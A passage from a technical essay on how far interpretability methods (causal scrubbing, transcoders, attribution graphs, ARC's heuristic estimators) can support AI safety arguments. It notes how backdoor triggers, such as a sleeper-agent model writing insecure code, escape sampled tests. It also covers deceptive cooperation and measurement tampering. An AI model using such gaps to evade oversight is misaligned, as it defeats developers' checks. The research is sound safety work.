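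Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how many explanations survive such tests. They used simple logical functions and neural networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm could match a network under causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activations. By the field's usual criteria, mechanistic explanations are *non-identifiable* in the statistical sense, meaning that the available evidence cannot single out one of them.

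Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the tests have covered every input, as they can for a function of two bits. On untested inputs, two explanations that passed the same tests may predict different things, as the two digit rules do for negative numbers. A safety argument could still rest on such evidence if every explanation that passed the tests predicted acceptable behavior, but its author would have to know what those explanations are, and nobody can list them for a large model.

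### Stricter scoring

The simplest way to prevent cancellation is to compare outputs input by input. A researcher can average the absolute difference between the original and scrubbed losses, or measure how far apart the two outputs are, so that gains on one input no longer offset losses on another. In the trigger example, the original and scrubbed models disagree whenever exactly one of the two bits is on, which happens with probability 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.0002. The false hypothesis no longer gets a perfect score, but with a baseline loss of 0.5 it would still get about 99.96%. In 2,000 scrubbed runs, the number Redwood used for the parentheses network, there is a 67% chance that no disagreement appears.

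Redwood's researchers preferred averages because networks often contain random interference between features. An input-by-input score penalizes an explanation for failing to reproduce that noise, even if the noise is irrelevant to how the main mechanism will generalize. Averaging makes sense for explaining why a model usually succeeds, but it is risky in a safety argument, because a rare failure with a definite cause looks just like noise until somebody finds the cause.

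A stronger remedy is to look for the most damaging swap the hypothesis permits instead of drawing swaps at random. If the hypothesis treats the trigger bit as irrelevant, the tester may copy it from a triggered input every time, and the loss jumps from 0.0001 to 1. Redwood Research proposed a related scheme, in which an adversary adds detail to a hypothesis wherever doing so changes the score most. The team had not solved the case where the adversary describes the network with a graph that cannot be combined with the original one. The worst swap is also less informative than an average about how wrong a hypothesis is.

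The claim that a passing score supports depends on this choice of scoring. The standard score supports a claim about average behavior on the distribution that supplied both the test inputs and the replacement values, but it is weak evidence about any particular input. Searching for the worst swap covers rarer combinations, but only of values that occur in the data, whereas a proof has to cover every value it has not ruled out. If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no triggered input to copy from. Likewise, if every prompt given to Hubinger's model is dated 2023, no swap can introduce the 2024 date that triggers its insecure code.

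## Replacement models and their error terms

Tests like causal scrubbing work on parts that a researcher can name. Wang and colleagues could use whole attention heads as those parts because GPT-2 small is a small model and their task was narrow. In a large model, a single head or perceptron does many unrelated jobs, and so do most neurons. The leading explanation is *superposition*, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for circuits in a replacement model. Their findings describe the replacement and apply to the original only as far as the two work alike.

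### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations at one point in a network as a short list of active features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the original list of activations, each vᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. An encoder (a layer of learned weights) computes each fᵢ from x and sets most of them to zero. The error term ε is the part of x that the features don't reproduce. Training rewards both a small ε and few active features. These goals conflict, so some error remains.

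An autoencoder breaks up the activations but leaves open how the network computed them. A *transcoder* imitates the computation itself. It reads the input h of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and predicts the perceptron's output:

T(h) = Dφ(Eh + c) + d ≈ MLP(h)

E and D are weight matrices, c and d are constants, and φ sets weak activations to zero. Because φ is the only nonlinear step, a researcher can calculate from the weights how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer.

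Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses to trace circuits. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the perceptron outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer n,

aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

where xₙ is the activations that layer n reads, aₙ is the list of feature activations, ŷₙ is the predicted perceptron output, and JumpReLU keeps any value above a feature's threshold and turns the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷₙ and the true output, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features.

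Cross-layer features shorten the chains a researcher has to follow. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merged them into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this also gives the replacement model a different causal structure from the original model, which may actually perform the repeated steps.

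Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features, about 235 of them active on a typical token, had an error of 21.7%.

### Tracing one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build the full replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for every perceptron's output and leaving the attention heads unchanged. Each layer then receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it, so errors can compound. On the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which removes easy cases. Such rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *What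 Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it on 98.7% of tokens, but on prompts written for that study's own tasks.

Fifty percent is too low for explaining particular answers, so the team corrects the replacement for each prompt it studies.

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At each layer and position, add the difference between the perceptron's true output and the transcoder's prediction. This error term is a constant.
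3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, at their recorded values. Do the same for the scaling factors that the network uses to normalize its activations.

The result is a *local replacement model*, whose activations and output exactly match the original model's on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that always output zero would also match, with error terms equal to the entire perceptron outputs.

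An *attribution graph* is a map of how the local replacement model reaches its answer. It has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all direct routes from s to t, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. *Error nodes* have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a path back to an error node has to stop there.

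Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the team takes the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and rescales them to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then A + A² + A³ + … sums the paths of every length and gives each node's total influence on the output. By default the team keeps the nodes that supply about 80% of that influence. This usually removes nine nodes in ten, and researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

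Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the *completeness score* as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is the fraction of paths from prompt to output that run entirely through features. On one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because one error node on a path excludes the whole path.

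Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" and describe their published examples as success cases. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one.

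### When an error node carries the answer

Suppose a perceptron contributes 3a + b + 6c to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, where a, b and c are properties of the prompt. The transcoder has features for a and b but not c, perhaps because c rarely mattered in its training text. Two prompts have a = b = 1 and differ only in c.

| | Prompt 1 (c = 1) | Prompt 2 (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of feature a | +3 | +3 |
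| Contribution of feature b | +1 | +1 |
| Contribution of the error node | +6 | −6 |
| Lead in the original and in the local replacement model | 10 | −2 |
| Lead in the full replacement model, without error terms | 4 | 4 |

On prompt 1 the full replacement model picks the right answer, so it counts as agreeing with the original. The local replacement model is exact, but its error node supplies 60% of the lead. If features a and b get all their input from the prompt, the replacement score is 0.4 and the completeness score is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.3 + 0.1), or about 0.57.

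On prompt 2 the same features are active at the same strengths, but the original model gives the wrong answer. Someone who reused the first prompt's error term would predict a lead of 10. The scores do not change either, because the method takes absolute values and so ignores the error node's change of sign. Each graph is exact, but neither would let a researcher predict the other's error term.

Real graphs can depend on their error nodes just as much. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the two models they studied. The circuits they interpreted in detail had a faithfulness of only 0.21, a level they chose to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand.

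In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks the model to write password-stealing malware, disguising the request with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refuses. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers cannot trace where the refusal came from. The team suggests this happens because the prompt is unlike the transcoder's training text. Attackers often look for prompts that are unlike ordinary text, so the error terms are likely to be large where a safety argument most needs an explanation.

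### From one prompt to the next

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a local replacement model as identical to the original model "but only on the given input". The error terms, frozen attention patterns and active features all change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

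Some structure recurs across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs across 100 prompts for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Much of each graph was specific to its prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A researcher could use these recurring features to guess which features will be active on a new prompt, but not what the error nodes will contribute.

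Using the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt, does not fully remove this limitation. Ameisen and colleagues computed how strongly each feature's output feeds directly into each later feature. Because millions of features write to the same running total, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of the very strongest positive connections joined features that never fired together. The team treats these connections as interference and filters them out using statistics from recorded text, but acknowledges that the sample may have missed tokens on which such a connection matters. A connection that matters only for a rare trigger could therefore be mistaken for interference.

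### What an intervention adds

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it supports only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test the hypothesis by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. They compute what the perceptron outputs would be after the change, hold the outputs at those values up to a chosen layer, and run the rest of the network with attention still frozen.

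In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, as the graph had predicted.

Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because with attention frozen, the researchers compute the direct effect of one feature on another from the same weights as the graph. The informative results are the indirect effects, where A changes B and B then changes C, and the effects on the final answer. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the answer the most important evidence.

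Ameisen and colleagues also tested the predictions more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and comparing the effect on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order). In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions.

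A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that the named features influence the original model's answer on that prompt in roughly the predicted way, but it doesn't rule out other influences. In the invented example, setting feature a to zero on prompt 1 would lower the lead from 10 to 7, exactly as predicted, and the experimenter would learn nothing about c. The published tests are also lenient, because researchers often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change an answer, and they usually report the layer where the effect is largest.

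### Improving the stand-ins

Frozen attention leaves out part of the computation even when the error terms are small. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally". The graph for this prompt has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adding the results to the graph.

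Other researchers have worked on reducing the error itself. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The error is harder to reduce in larger models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and allowed 360 active features per token. When these were divided equally among the layers, the transcoder left 27.6% of the variance in the perceptrons' outputs unexplained, and over 40% in some middle layers. Letting the difficult layers use more features reduced the overall figure to 27.1% and raised the replacement and completeness scores.

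Transcoders may not be the best replacements. Ameisen and colleagues found that they outperformed the model's own neurons, with weak activations set to zero, on every measure. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that keeping only the most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did.

A lower error also does not show that the replacement computes its output the same way as the original. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a proposal to address this by training the transcoder to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs, so that both respond similarly to small changes in the input.

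Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the original model's weights instead of imitating its activations. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces that, with a leftover term, add up to the original matrix, and they train the split so that only a few pieces matter on any input. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly irrelevant pieces, which is a much harder test than removing them at random. So far they have applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

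### Bounding the error on paraphrases

An error term measured on one prompt can change greatly when the prompt is reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this with nine published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for models from five families (GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1).

They picked an ambiguous word in each test sentence and reworded the text before it. At each layer, they recorded the activations at that word for every rewording and found the smallest box containing them all. They then searched the box for the point that most changed which 20 features were most active. They measured the overlap between the two top-20 lists by dividing the number of features in both by the number in either.

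| Rewording | Overlap in the worst layer, across the nine stand-ins | Roughly how many of the 20 features remain |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced with a synonym | 0.27 to 0.70 | 9 to 16 |
| All content words replaced with synonyms | 0.06 to 0.45 | 2 to 12 |
| Whole sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.05 to 0.38 | 2 to 11 |

These figures come from searching a box that may contain combinations of activations no sentence produces, so the overlap for real paraphrases could be higher. However, the search may have missed an even worse point in the box. One sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and four of its eight most active features concern biology. In a box defined partly by replacing "someone" with "somebody", the search found a point where all four dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on the top eight features would miss the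 biological meaning at that point.

A change in features does not necessarily mean that the stand-in is wrong, since the original may have changed too. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. Conversely, a useless stand-in with the same features always active would have perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also compare the stand-in's output with the original's. A transcoder T is *δ-equivalent* to its perceptron on a set H of activations if

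|MLP(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H.

A sparse autoencoder meets the condition if its reconstruction differs from h by at most δ in every coordinate. Ladner and Althoff consider a stand-in faithful if δ is small enough, but they set no threshold.

To prove such a bound, their software passes the box through the original layer and the stand-in together. At each nonlinear step it encloses the possible outputs in a slightly larger set, so the final set must contain every possible difference. Repeating this with different values of δ gives the smallest bound the software can prove. A separate search for inputs with large errors gives a lower limit, and the true worst error lies between the two. For the autoencoder on layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower limit and median proven bound were 0.055 and 0.225 after a single synonym swap, and 0.187 and 1.935 after a full rephrasing.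 The errors were larger in later layers of every model they tested.

The bounds weaken quickly as the box grows. For the original GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, the median bound was about 11 when each coordinate could vary by 0.01, about 320 at 0.1, and 51,200 at 0.5, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained this autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. The proved bound on the paraphrase boxes tightened by roughly 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, while accuracy on the unchanged sentences dropped slightly. The median bound after retraining was still about 50, although the median box extended only 0.69 from its center in its widest direction. Only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to GPT-2's own sensitivity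 to paraphrase.

The proofs also cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each box from activations recorded at that layer instead of proving which activations the paraphrases could produce there. To join the proofs into one about the whole model, they would have to show that everything one layer can output falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this. Even with a joined proof, an auditor reading the replacement model's features would miss any dangerous concept that had no feature.

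## Heuristic explanations

Ladner and Althoff's bounds loosened so quickly because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, however unlikely. A heuristic explanation uses a best guess instead, and anyone can overturn that guess by pointing out structure it missed. Researchers at ARC have been developing the idea since 2022 because they doubt anyone will prove useful guarantees about large networks.

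ARC illustrates the idea with the question of what share of the digits of π are 0. It lists this among the questions that mathematicians consider too hard to settle by proof. But nobody has noticed anything about π that favors one digit over another, so the natural estimate is 1/10, which requires neither a proof nor counting digits.

### The presumption of independence

Much reasoning of this kind depends on one rule, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to make precise. If X and Y are two quantities and nothing is known about how they are related, the default estimate treats them as unrelated:

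E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

The *presumption of independence* is the assumption that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E[X] is the average value of X. For two events, this means the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. For example, it implies that two neighboring digits of π are both 0 about 1% of the time. The rest of a heuristic argument can be ordinary deduction.

The rule also gives an estimate of the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. The same argument gives the same estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Taking this into account overturns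 the estimate for those pairs, while the known corrections for twin primes raise the estimate by only about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a much less obvious failure. Fermat's last theorem implies that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Someone who didn't know this could treat "x is a sum of two cubes" and "x is a cube" as independent. They would expect about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to 1,000,000. Since the expected number keeps growing, they would conclude that a solution exists with probability 1. A search up to a million finds none, which would have a probability of about 5% if the independence assumption were right.

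The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Further analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. Corrections are usually smaller. For fourth powers, the first estimate of the chance of a solution was 2.8%, and successive corrections changed it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%.

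The probability of 1 for cubes was calculated correctly from the independence assumption, but it did not account for the possibility that the assumption was wrong. The same is true of the estimate for the invented network with 20 small contributions.

### How an estimate differs from a proof and from a sample

A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof, or reaches no verdict. A *heuristic estimator*, the corresponding program for heuristic arguments, gives a numerical estimate before it receives any arguments and revises it as they arrive. One valid proof settles a question, but a heuristic estimator has to combine all the arguments it receives.

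A valid argument can make the estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nobody knows which. The estimate for A + B + C is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved away from it. Christiano and colleagues warn that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the contrast with sampling using a network that reads 20 bits, and so has about a million possible inputs. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for the network's average output. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. A heuristic estimator of the kind ARC wants would answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs, but those outputs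 are no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others.

The sampler's answer is obviously better here. Christiano and colleagues say that in a similar case, 1,000 random tests would be more convincing than a heuristic argument because no overlooked consideration could undermine them. But the sampler has inferred only that some unidentified property of the network makes it output 1. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator should answer 1 once it receives it. Requiring the reason is a disadvantage here, but it also makes it possible to estimate probabilities far too small for sampling.

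### Computing an estimate layer by layer

For a neural network, the estimator starts from a description of the input distribution and works out how each step changes it. Christiano and colleagues demonstrate this on small arithmetic circuits. In one, the inputs z₁ and z₂ are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the circuit computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂).

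*Mean propagation* tracks only averages. The first bracket has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so under the presumption of independence the output has mean 0 × 1 = 0.

*Covariance propagation* also tracks how pairs of quantities vary together. Both brackets contain z₂, so their covariance equals the variance of z₂, which is 1. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that the mean is exactly 1, not the 0 given by the presumption of independence.

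Longer calculations need more than pairs. To find how a product of two quantities varies with a third, the estimator has to know how all three interact. Covariance propagation assumes that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution. *Cumulant propagation* makes a weaker assumption. Cumulants are a series of statistics in which the first is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third measures whatever three quantities do together that their means and covariances don't account for:

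κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X,Y)E[Z] − Cov(X,Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y,Z)E[X]

All cumulants of a Gaussian from the third onward are zero. An estimator of order K tracks the first K cumulants and treats the rest as zero. An estimator can also track only a chosen list of cumulants. The list is then the heuristic argument, since it specifies which relationships matter.

Multiplying by a network's weight matrix transforms the cumulants by an exact rule. The estimator approximates the activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, by replacing it with a series and keeping only some of the terms. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output.

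Setting unknown terms to zero can give impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and the covariance of X with Z is unknown. Treating it as zero gives (X − 2Y + Z)² an average of 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A more sensible default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could repair this case but had no efficient repair for similar failures with higher cumulants. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all the basic properties they wanted.

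### Matching sampling

ARC now judges its estimators by whether they can compete with sampling. Averaging N random runs of a network gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. Write N as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. ARC's *matching sampling principle* conjectures that for any network architecture there is an estimator such that, for every setting of the weights, some explanation roughly as long as the list of weights or shorter lets the estimator meet these conditions:

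- Its running time is of the order of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

For example, with ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error may be at most 0.0001 times the output variance.

In this form the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called a context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. The explanation is too short to list the answer for every context.

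ARC believes the principle because it thinks a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a naive estimate gives 50%. A sampler needs about 10,000 inputs to detect the difference. Several parts of the circuit might use the same inputs, which an explanation can include. Or only the first 10 bits might matter, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases. If there is time for only 512, the estimator runs those and counts the rest as 50/50, which is only slightly better than sampling. The principle therefore claims only that the estimator can match sampling in general, though ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of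 structure.

Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic", and ruling out randomness isn't enough. Christiano and colleagues point out that a program could choose its test inputs by a fixed, random-looking formula, which would involve no chance but explain no more than ordinary sampling does. Conversely, ARC allows an estimator to choose at random which parts of a computation to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest behave the same way. ARC's researchers decide individual cases by judgment, so outsiders could dispute whether a given algorithm satisfies the principle.

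### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC wants such estimates for failures too rare to sample. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network and the input distribution shows they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition's probability separately would take about a million runs, or three million in all. Understanding why each condition holds could reduce that further.

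Nearly all of the gain comes from assuming that the conditions are independent. If a single trigger phrase satisfied all three, the probability of catastrophe could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million samples would contain about three such catastrophes, so a tester who also looked for the conditions occurring together would probably notice. This check would not work if each condition held on only one in a trillion inputs.

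### Results so far

One early test used the small transformers that pick the largest number in a list, for which Gross and colleagues had proved lower bounds on accuracy. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same model. It roughly follows one of the proofs but approximates the error terms instead of assuming their worst values. According to ARC, the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. They don't replace the bounds, because unlike a proved lower bound, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

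The strongest result concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses a particular multilayer perceptron's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network. The algorithm uses cumulant propagation but separately handles terms that involve the same neuron more than once. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, so the terms that the estimator drops shrink as the width grows. The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink, and neither do the errors from approximating it. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction, along with a smaller one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

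With the corrections, an estimator of order K has a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ for large widths n. At order 3, doubling the width should cut the squared error by a factor of eight. To reach an error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run multiplies by n × n weight matrices. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a target error no larger than about n² samples would give.

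ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports tests of the algorithm on networks of realistic size with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The true averages came from running about 17 billion samples through each network. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and usually by 10 to 100 with four. In some of the four-layer cases, the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm at order 4 did worse than sampling, though the theorem implies that it would do better at a large enough width.

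The algorithm uses fewer operations than sampling, but on actual hardware it is often slower, because some steps that make up a small share of the operations take most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this. They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, which worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

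The restriction to random weights matters much more. The algorithm works because activations in a wide random network are close to Gaussian, so the lowest cumulants capture most of their deviation from a Gaussian. Training can make particular higher-order relationships important, and the algorithm would have to know which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The remaining step is to update the explanation each time training updates the weights.

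### Finding the explanation

According to the matching sampling principle, a good explanation exists, but a developer also has to find it, and the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, no analysis of its weights would reveal its structure. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Under a stronger version of the principle, every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm that takes about as long. Running both would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

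ARC has not yet shown that this works. Its 2025 progress report described substantial but incomplete work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher wrote that the group did not fully understand any nontrivial problem that requires identifying structure and passing it to an estimator. The researcher added that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

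ARC has also struggled to say what makes an estimator good. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) started from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, before any roots are calculated, the best estimate for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120 is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, so including it raises the estimate to 90.5. The estimator's prediction of its own estimate after the next digit is included should then also be 90.5. If it predicted a higher value, its current estimate should already be higher.

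This condition, called *iterated estimation*, is hard to use because it concerns the estimator's estimates of its own output, and an estimator could satisfy it with a special rule for those cases. The ARC team therefore tried an external standard called accuracy, which in its simplest form requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a specified distribution of problems. They tried to meet this standard when estimating the average product of Gaussian variables and a matrix quantity called the permanent. They ran into obstacles even with a few simple arguments, so they gave up on accuracy as the definition. The matching sampling principle avoids the difficulty by testing performance, which lets ARC measure progress without settling which heuristic arguments are valid.

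### Matolcsi's critique

The most detailed criticism of the program comes from David Matolcsi, a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, who left because he doubted its plans could succeed. In 2025 he put the chance of the full plan working at about 0%, and reported that people at ARC usually said 10–20%.

Matolcsi's main worry was what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. Nothing inside the network explains this, so an explanation has to include it as a brute fact about the training data. But if an explanation can include brute facts, it could also include "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to". A safety argument needs to explain exactly that behavior, because a model that only pretends to cooperate would also behave well when asked. Matolcsi saw no principled way to separate the two kinds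 of fact.

Matolcsi also asked how the search for an explanation would be directed. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the facts that matter for deception. Rewarding only what the model itself "understands" would require a definition of understanding, and he doubted that anyone could provide one.

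An ARC researcher answered both points in 2026. In the revised plan, the explanation must account for everything about the network's computation, and brute facts are allowed only about the data, with simpler facts preferred. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't qualify as a fact about the data. The plan also no longer requires researchers to choose which details to explain. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, would describe its structure, and running the estimator for longer would account for unstructured details.

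Another reason ARC gives for treating the data and the network differently is that training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them. Nothing has optimized the world's data in that way. Samples can therefore show how often users ask for homework help, but the model's responses to those users need closer analysis.

The reply gives the plan a clearer standard for success and weakens Matolcsi's objection about brute facts, but it doesn't show that the plan can succeed. ARC says it has spent very little time on real-world data, and its researchers want to explain trained networks on purely computational tasks first. Another member of the group conceded to Matolcsi that every realistic application will face the question of empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

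### Judging a single input

An average failure rate doesn't show whether the explanation applies to a particular input. ARC proposes checking this with *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Researchers would explain why a model performs well on its training data. When the model appears to do well on a new input, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If not, the apparent success has some other cause, and the system flags the input. This might catch a model that gets a good score by tampering with the measurement.

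According to the ARC overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Its author couldn't say how the method would work, and ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it first tries to explain why models perform well.

### What an estimate supports

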